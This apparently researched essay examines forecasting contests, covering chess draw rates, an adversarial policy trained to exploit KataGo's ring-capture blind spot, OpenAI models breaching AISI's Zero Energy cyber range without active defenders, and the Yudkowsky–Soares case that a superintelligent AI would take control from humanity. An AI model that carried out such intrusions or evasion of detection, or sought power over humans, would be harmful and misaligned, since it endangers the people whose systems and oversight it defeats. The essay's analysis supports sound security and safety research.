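Until someone solves chess, games between very strong players are the best evidence about perfect play. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero drew against itself more often when it had more time, and suggests that the starting position may be a draw with perfect play. According to *Fairer Chess* (2021), 98% of AlphaZero's games at one minute per move were draws.

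Correspondence chess has a longer record. Players may take days over a move and now use any engine. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the world championship finals.

| Final | Years | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 of 120 | 75% |
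| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |

The last figure makes wins look more common than they were. One player lost 13 of 16 games, apparently mostly by forfeit, and a clerical error decided another game. Leaving such cases aside, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in the other 120 games. A forum thread started by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, recorded 55 draws in the next final, then nine wins that appeared after one of the finalists had died. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them in draws, according to Tani's (2026) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* to the sport's governing body. Players tend to agree to quick draws in quiet positions, so the unfinished games may include a win.

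In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, winner of the 32nd final, describes how hard winning has become. In one game Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make the opponent advance one pawn. The next step of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after that long. Edwards had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw.

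These draws are consistent with perfect play but do not prove it. Uski joked that the finalists were 17 versions of Stockfish. If all the players rely on similar engines, they may share a mistake that none of them can exploit.

Human players at the board draw less often. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (Qi, 2026) puts the rate at up to 65–75% for elite players and 95% for top engines. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) examined classical games from 2015 onwards and found that in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, players drew more often than in any month before the pandemic. One possible cause is Stockfish 12, a much stronger free engine released in 2020, but the study had no data on who used it, so other changes in preparation may explain the rise.

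Equal strength alone does not make a draw likely. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) had Stockfish play itself at three weakened settings, with nominal ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500. In its second experiment, 18.8% of games were drawn at 1320, 12.7% at 2000 and 24.2% at 2500. When two equally matched players both make mistakes, one of them usually wins, but nobody can say in advance which one.

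### What the choice of opening does

The Top Chess Engine Championship seems to contradict the trend towards draws. Its final is a 100-game match between the competition's two best programs. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the final that ended in February 2019, but only 36 in the one that ended in April 2026.

The organisers choose openings that give one side a comfortable advantage, and the two programs take turns playing that side. By 2022, according to the African Chess Confederation, engines had improved so much that only heavily biased openings could separate them. Sometimes the advantage is too large, and each program wins when it plays the favoured side. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) records that 47% of games in the final of the 27th season ended in draws, and that the programs had almost no freedom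 to vary the opening.

Stockfish's developers faced the same problem when they tested new versions against old ones, with about 90% of games ending in draws. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl (2021) expected a new collection of unbalanced openings to reduce this to about 50%.

The fall in draws is therefore weak evidence of how chess would end with perfect play from its normal starting position. It does show that the starting position can affect the result more than the players do. *Fairer Chess* counted 49 decisive games between Stockfish and Leela, and White won all of them. When an opening is heavily biased, knowing which side it favours may be more useful for predicting the winner than knowing which program is playing White.

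### Two strong players or none

People who know nothing about chess strategy also draw often. Someone who picks legal moves at random rarely finds checkmate, so the game tends to continue until too few pieces remain or it reaches a move limit. In *ChessArena* (2025), a competition for language models, a player that moved at random lost 67 games and drew 126. Ninety of the draws came from the move limit, 23 from too few pieces and 11 from stalemate. Its opponents could at least sometimes checkmate it, so two random players would probably draw even more often.

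As a rough illustration, suppose two random players draw 85% of their games and split the rest equally. Each then has a 92.5% chance of a draw or better. On this baseline, a draw amounts to 0.11 bits of optimization power and a win to 3.7 bits. If two near-perfect players draw 98% of their games, a single draw favours the hypothesis that the players are strong over the hypothesis that they are random by only about 1.15 to one. Even ten draws in a row favour it by only about four to one.

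The draw scores so few bits because the baseline replaces both players with random ones. If we replace only White and leave Black unchanged, White will almost always lose. Against that baseline, White's draw is worth many bits, and so is Black's if we replace Black instead. Both players are playing well, but each prevents the other from winning. An observer can discover this by replacing one of them or by checking the moves for mistakes, but not from the result alone.

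One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that checkers no longer requires any optimization power, because a program can now play it correctly as mechanically as water runs downhill. Another replied that having a solution doesn't mean that finding it took no optimization. The measure depends on how improbable the result is, so a program that looks up its moves scores the same as one that works them out, provided that they reach the same result and are measured against the same baseline.

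### When both sides can gain

Two forecasts of success contradict each other only if the target regions do not overlap. Qi points out that chess players care about tournament standings and qualification as well as the result of each game. Suppose two equal players meet in the last round, and each needs at least a draw to qualify. If they both play to win, each has a 25% chance of losing and a 75% chance of qualifying. If they agree to a draw, both qualify. Both target regions include a draw, so an observer can confidently predict that both players will succeed.

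When two players' interests are exactly opposed, they cannot both do better than what each can secure alone, because the minimax theorem shows that the payoffs they can secure add up to the total available. When their rankings of outcomes partly agree, some outcomes may be better for both than what each could secure alone. A forecaster can expect two strong optimizers to look for such outcomes, though it may be hard to predict how they will divide the gain.

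Two equally strong players can also draw. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes the trial of a scoring system that breaks ties in correspondence tournaments. According to readers in the discussion, a win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, each player earns two points, unless one has more material, in which case that player earns three and the opponent one. The two players' points therefore total five in a decisive game but only four in a draw.

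Suppose two players met twice under these rules. Two draws would give them four points each, but one win each would give them five. They might secretly agree to trade wins, although this would be cheating. The player who won the first game could then refuse to lose the second. If that game were drawn, that player would finish with seven points and the other with two, so a player who foresaw this would not agree to lose first. Both would end up with four points unless they could make the promise binding, and playing better chess would not help them do that.

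## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

A checkers program that follows the stored proof cannot lose to any opponent. Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so confidence in a Go program has to come from its record. In 2022, researchers tested how reliable such a record is by training an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to amateurs.

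In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group.

### How strong KataGo is

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Like Leela Chess Zero, it combines a neural network with search. The number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move, measures how much it searches.

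*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated KataGo's strength by comparing it with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The researchers assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which would make it at least 400 rating points stronger, though 20 straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. They then used games between programs to rate KataGo relative to ELF OpenGo. By this estimate, the version of KataGo they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is about 4500, more than 600 points above the top human.

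A match in July 2026 gave more direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. He thought people could not beat AI in an even game, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game and won the other two, but still would not say that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would need about three extra stones to play KataGo on equal terms, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026).

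### Training an opponent for KataGo

During a game, Wang and colleagues' program, the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage came from its training, when the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, though they did not use the numbers inside the network. The copy of KataGo it trained against also stayed the same while the adversary learned.

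1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against an early, weak version of KataGo that does not search.
2. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo's normal search assumes an opponent that plays like KataGo.
4. Once it wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later version. After reaching the latest one, it faces more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

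The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. It beat KataGo playing without search 99.9% of the time. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against this patched version. It wins by capturing large groups, and it also beats KataGo without the patch.

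| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits. At ten million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of what the researchers estimate KataGo's training took. The adversary played about a million games in training, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

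Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo but loses to ordinary amateurs. Its 97.3% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 620 points over KataGo, which is itself more than 600 points above the best human. Under the Elo formula, the sum of these differences would give the adversary a 99.9% chance of beating the best human.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A professional given nine extra stones would be practically certain to beat anyone playing normally.

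### The error on the board

The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur could easily do. Instead it plays elsewhere, and it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

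Wu's suggested explanation, summarized in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is that KataGo may have learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. If the network passes the count from each stone to its neighbours, it could count the same liberty again after going round the loop. In a comment quoted in *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that a simple method of this kind would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training did little to push the network towards a better one. He was more than 70% confident that the cause was a combination of the network's design and a shortage of examples.

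Self-play did not correct the error, because both sides misjudged rings in the same way. A program that rates a ring as safe is unlikely to attack it, and such rings seldom arise by accident. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years.

Other programs make the same mistake. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People using the method by hand have also beaten both programs and FineArt, whose code is not public.

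### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions with this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each, they trained new adversaries against a fixed copy of the defended program. The last column gives the total computing power used to train the adversary as a percentage of that used to train the program it attacked. They estimate this figure at 10% for the original attack.

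| Defence | Visits | New adversary's win rate | Relative computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
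| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With a moderate amount of search, the final program beat every adversary it had trained against, but not the next one they trained. It was also weaker in ordinary games, where the original KataGo beat it 66% of the time at 4,096 visits.

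The third defence tested part of Wu's explanation. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A new adversary still beat it 78% of the time with rings, even when the transformer used twice as many visits. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the whole cause, though a shortage of examples still could be. The 467% figure overstates the computing power used for this attack because it includes training the original adversary. The additional training took less computing power than training the transformer.

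One new adversary, which did not use rings, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits but much less often against deeper search. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the error with rings.

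The same comment suggests why the defences did not generalize. Fights around rings differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, the space inside it and the number of liberties on each side. An adversary that has found one exploitable flaw gains little from finding another, so training against it corrects one or two flaws and leaves many others.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 openings that already contained rings, the original adversary succeeded 24% of the time against the mixed network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, the researchers didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, which is the test that earlier defences failed.

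KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later release based on transformers. These networks are stronger than earlier ones in normal play, but that does not show whether a newly trained adversary could beat them. The most recent KataGo version in these attack studies dates from May 2024.

### Average and worst-case strength

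A program's record is an average over the opponents it has played. Like a regulator's average guarantee, it puts no limit on how badly the program could score against the most damaging possible opponent. Suppose KataGo scores 99% against ordinary opponents and 3% against opponents who use rings. If one opponent in a million uses rings, its average score is 98.9999%, so even a very large record would hardly show the weakness.

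In game theory, a player's exploitability is the gap between the result that perfect play guarantees and the player's own worst-case result. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play in Go guarantees an average score of at least 50%. KataGo scored 2.7% against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least about 47 percentage points. Failing to find an attack does not prove that a program is safe unless the search covers every possibility, as the proof for checkers did.

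A forecaster who doesn't know the opponent has to estimate the chance that the opponent has prepared an attack on this particular program. If that chance is 20% and the other figures are as above, KataGo's chance of winning is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 80%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the opponent has prepared an attack.

The adversary plays Go badly, but it came from a powerful training process that used about six years of processor time to search for ways to beat one opponent. Describing these games simply as a weak optimizer beating a strong one would therefore be misleading. The adversary's success is less surprising if we count the training process as part of the optimizer. Pelrine's wins show that an attack can take little effort to repeat once somebody has found it.

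### Practice against a fixed copy

The most important objection to these results is that the attackers could practise as much as they liked. The adversary lost almost all its early games, but these used only computing time, and KataGo learned nothing from them. The same adversary won only 3.5% to 6.1% of its games against the two other programs, which it had not practised against. An attacker would have a much harder task if every game were played for real and the opponent remembered it.

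Practice also helps people who play normally. Shin spent months studying KataGo before the match, where he concentrated on territory rather than relying on aggressive fighting. Son reports that an unexpected second move by KataGo in the first game made a month of this preparation useless. Shin was able to adjust before the next game, and he won it.

An attacker can sometimes beat a program without having a copy of it. People learned the ring attack from games against KataGo and could use it on FineArt because both programs had the same flaw. Keeping a program secret gives limited protection if its developers used methods similar to those behind a public program.

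### More search, and learning during the contest

Letting KataGo search for longer helped, and against some attacks it helped a great deal. One adversary trained against the program from the nine-round defence won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

Search was much less effective against the original adversary. According to KataGo's training site, doubling the program's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 rating points in games between its own networks. Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million visits, about 11 doublings, reduced the adversary's advantage from about 620 points to 160, or only about 40 points per doubling. The comparison is rough, because the gains from search may shrink at such depths and the result at ten million visits is based on 50 games. But it suggests that more search helps far less against an opponent who exploits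 an error in the network than against an ordinary one.

A program that learned during the contest might do better. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They suggest defences that update while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, but did not test any. Such a defender would have to recognize the attack in time, and the attacker could adapt as well. The defender could lose a few games in a long series while it learned, but learning from a defeat would come too late in a single decisive game.

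### Other contests

The conditions that helped the attackers are common with software. Someone who wants to get a harmful program past a virus scanner can buy the scanner and test new versions at home until one gets through. Attackers can do the same with any AI model they can download and run privately. If a model is available only over the internet, its owner can limit the number of attempts, look for suspicious ones and change the model.

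These conditions are rarer in contests between people, companies or armies. Nobody can copy a rival general exactly and fight a million practice battles against the copy, and a rival who notices a trick can respond differently next time. An attacker can still study past behaviour or practise against imitations, as Leela's developers did with programs that play like people, but the results will depend on how accurate the imitation is.

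It is unclear whether Go programs are unusually easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues accept that they may be, but Tseng and colleagues expected Go to favour defenders, because the programs are far better than people and an attacker can make only legal moves. In settings where an attacker has more options, there may be more errors to find, but each attempt may also take more resources and be easier to notice.

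## AI attacks on a test network without active defenders

The researchers who beat KataGo looked for weaknesses in a fixed copy of the program. Tests of how well AI models can break into computer networks usually also give the attacker a fixed opponent. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-protected test network in every run they completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. AISI disclosed that nobody was defending the network during the attacks.

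### The network and the result

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks and defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for office work, administration and research. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves one workstation for administrators, and runs software that automatically protects individual machines.

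AISI worked on the network for five months with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike an earlier AISI range, Zero Energy had no planted route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. So nobody knew beforehand whether any attacker could reach the target.

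A run succeeded if the model gained administrator control of the research part, which it had to prove by retrieving an encoded form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models this goal and no further instructions.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
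| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

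Several conditions made the attack easier. The models ran without the safeguards that restrict cyberattacks in their public versions. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. One of Windows's protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. But the network had no careless users or neglected old equipment, which often help attackers in real companies.

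Because of the setup error, the runs began as if the attacker had already got inside, which security testers call assumed compromise. The runs provide little evidence about breaking in from outside. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the defences were not trivial.

### Defences that cannot respond

Unlike an indifferent disturbance such as the weather, the network's protections had been chosen by people to stop attackers. But those people did nothing more once the attack began. The AI could try one route after another, and nobody would close the one that turned out to be open.

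An active defender watches for signs of an intruder, disconnects machines, changes passwords and removes the intruder's access. Zero Energy's protective software could react automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its warnings or changed the network in response.

If the defender can respond, an attacker needs an answer to every possible response, as a player does to force a win in a game. If the defender can't respond, one successful sequence of moves is enough. An attack that works whatever the defender does will therefore also work when the defender does nothing, but an attack that works against a passive defender may fail against an active one.

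The AISI result therefore supports only the conclusion that the target could be reached from this starting position despite defences fixed in advance, and that the two Astra models can reliably find a way to it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so Laplace's rule of succession gives its next attempt on the same network a 93% chance of success. That estimate does not apply to a network with a security team. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, likewise said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

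OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability also doesn't require a model to have faced defenders who respond to its attacks. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

### A race against detection

During the Zero Energy runs, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. A failed experiment uses time and money, and if someone is watching the network, it may also reveal the intruder.

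We can treat an attack on a monitored network as a race between the attacker and the defender. The attack succeeds if the time the attacker needs to reach the target, T_A, is less than the time the defender needs to find and remove the attacker, T_D. AISI measured T_A on a network with no active defenders, where T_D was infinite.

If a security team has the same chance h of finding and removing the intruder each hour, an attack that takes t hours succeeds with probability (1 − h)^t.

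| Attack | Hours needed | Success if h = 1% | Success if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 | 95% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 15.4 | 86% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median run | 42.6 | 65% | 1% |

The values of h are invented, and a real attacker would probably work more slowly to avoid notice. But the calculation shows how a test without defenders can hide a large difference between models. Both models succeeded in all their completed runs, but if h were 10% an hour, a typical attack by the faster model would be about 18 times as likely to succeed.

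There is some evidence that the models have improved less at staying unnoticed than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. In evasion, the rates were 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. The change from no successes on Zero Energy to complete success might therefore have been smaller if someone had been watching. Short tasks are an imperfect guide to evasion in a long attack, which offers many more chances to make a mistake.

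In the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. "Hardened" has no fixed standard, so a forecast needs to specify which defences the target has.

Tests on other networks, published in June 2026, also found that AI attackers left warning signs when they faced defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also found that results varied greatly from run to run. The Astra models' consistent results on Zero Energy have made the finding about variation out of date, but not the one about warning signs. Haigh, too, expects attacks like these to be detectable, though detection helps only if someone acts on it in time.

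### AI defenders that act during the attack

A few researchers have put attackers and defenders on the same network at the same time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let an AI attacker work alone, then repeated the attack with AI defenders that could strengthen the network, watch for intrusions and respond to them.

In some scenarios, the attacker had to collect hidden markers called flags within an hour. In others, the researchers counted the machines it took over completely.

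| Scenario | Defender | Attacker's result without defender | With defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Most effective arrangement | All flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | Most effective arrangement | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | None |
| Company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 |
| Company network | Smaller model | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |

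On the company network, Opus 4.6 also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace the network's passwords and locked itself out. Noticing an intruder early does not shorten T_D if the defender cannot remove the intruder.

These effects are large, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from responding to attacks, because the defenders also hardened the machines. In the one-hour scenarios, Opus 4.6 took between 4 and 15 minutes to finish its first round of hardening. A network hardened the same way beforehand and then left alone might have stopped some of the same attacks. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the smaller model or for one that sells cyber ranges. The experiments also used older models, so they don't show how the Astra models would have done.

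Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such contests will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders draw on the same advances. They cite earlier hacking competitions between AI systems, in which Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. But finding no significant difference does not prove that the sides are equal, and a network can favour one side, as a biased opening does in chess.

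Locked Shields is a yearly exercise in which NATO members and their allies practise defending under attack. Computer Weekly reported plans for 16 teams to protect real industrial equipment under live attack in the 2026 exercise. That is much closer to a contest than Zero Energy was, but it was not designed to measure how often AI attackers succeed. There seems to be no published test of the Astra models, or any comparable model, against an experienced human security team, so nobody can give a well-supported estimate of an AI attacker's chances in such a contest.

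### Repairing faults beforehand

There is more evidence about AI systems that find and repair faults before an attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. It planted 70 flaws in software, and seven teams entered AI systems to find and fix them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the systems together found 54 flaws, or 77%, and repaired 43, at about $152 per fix. In the previous year's semifinal, teams had found 37%.

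No attacker was trying to use the flaws during the competition, so it measured how well AI can improve fixed defences. The competition ended with 27 of the 70 flaws unrepaired. How much these remaining flaws matter depends on how many an attacker needs. If any one flaw is enough, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each, the repairs reduce the attacker's chance of success from 97% to 75%. If an attack instead needs three particular flaws, and each had an independent 27-in-70 chance of escaping repair, about 6% of such attacks would remain possible.

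Over two weeks, AISI staff had several models look for configuration mistakes in a trial version of its own research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this advantage for defenders might narrow.

Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, which suits an automated system, while defenders often cannot tell whether an action has helped. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a mistaken repair can shut down the defender's business. A person therefore has to approve risky defensive actions, which takes time.

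This is a good reason to be cautious about results from test networks, where an AI defender can break something without stopping a hospital or bank from working. It applies less to repairs that people can test on a copy first. Martin also noted that by September 2026 software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably.

### More attempts and weaker targets

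AISI believes its result understates what the models can do, and called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the models could all improve their performance. In earlier work, AISI found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power.

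An attacker may also get many attempts. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI range with 32 steps, in three of ten runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. If each run has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 97%. Attempts can be cheap, too. The Decoder reports that a long run on an AISI range cost about $85 with one leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable model that anyone can download. But each run on a test network starts afresh, whereas a real company that detects the first attempt may be better prepared for the second.

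Attackers can avoid this problem by moving on to another company. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra has a 20% chance of breaching each of ten defended networks, as in the table above, and the results are independent. It then has an 89% chance of breaching at least one, and at $168 per attempt the ten attacks cost $1,680. Even if the chance were only 1% per network, an attacker who tried 100 networks would have a 63% chance of breaching at least one. So managers can reasonably expect their own company to survive an attack, even though a government expects some company to be broken into.

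The weakest real targets may also be easier than Zero Energy. Haigh thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Martin reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods. These cases show that weak targets exist, but not how common they are.

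Success without a defender can therefore overstate an attacker's chances against one well-defended network and understate the chance that some network will fall.

### What a test would have to measure

To support a forecast about a contest between attackers and defenders, a test would need to run the same attack under at least three conditions: on the original network, on a network that defenders have strengthened and then left alone, and against defenders who keep responding. Comparing the last two would show how much the continued response adds. AISI already plans to test attackers outside and inside the next version of Zero Energy, which would separate the difficulty of getting in from the difficulty of reaching the target afterwards.

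The testers would also have to record how long defenders took to notice and remove the attacker, whether the attacker kept its access, and how much the defenders disrupted the company's own services, since defenders can stop an intruder by shutting everything down. Repeated contests in which both sides remember earlier attempts would show which side learns faster. To estimate how many organisations are at risk, the testers would need a range of realistic networks, including badly maintained ones.

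Tests with active defenders would be expensive, mainly because of the defenders. If an attacker won six of 12 runs, its true success rate could be from about 21% to 79%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run, the attacks would cost $16,800, but a human security team would have to keep watch for more than 1,500 hours.

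## The forecast that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity

AISI could run an attack on its test network a dozen times and count the successes, but nobody has a record like that for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares nevertheless confidently predict that the AI would win. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* accompany a chapter titled "We'd Lose". In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes its description of a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively".

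The book's online supplement explains the forecast with the chess program Stockfish. According to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a smarter AI's exact actions are harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that the AI will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward. The book uses "steering" to mean choosing actions that bring about preferred outcomes.

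### Four premises

Applied to humanity, the forecast needs four premises.

1. The AI has a ranking of outcomes, stable enough to guide its actions for a long time.
2. The target region at the top of this ranking contains few or no futures in which humans survive or stay in control.
3. The AI steers better than all its opponents together.
4. It can reach the target region from the position in which it actually starts.

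If all four premises are true, humans will probably end up dead or powerless, even if nobody can say how. The argument about small targets supports this inference, but it gives much less support to the premises themselves.

| Premise | Support from the small-target argument | Separate evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable ranking | None | How AI systems behave in situations unlike their training |
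| Target region excludes humans | Some, if training takes little account of human survival | How closely developers can control what an AI aims at |
| Better steering than all opponents | None | Results against opponents who resist and have AI tools of their own |
| Reachable from the start | None | The AI's computers, money, access and allies |

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise by contrasting steering with prediction. Two systems that accurately predict the colour of the sky will agree, because there is only one sky to check against, but two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war will aim at different results. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement, concludes that making an AI more capable corrects its predictions but does not move its aims closer to what people want.

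The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that most goals an AI could have would be very bad for humans. It adds that not knowing the details does not make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as a lottery player does not have a 50% chance of winning.

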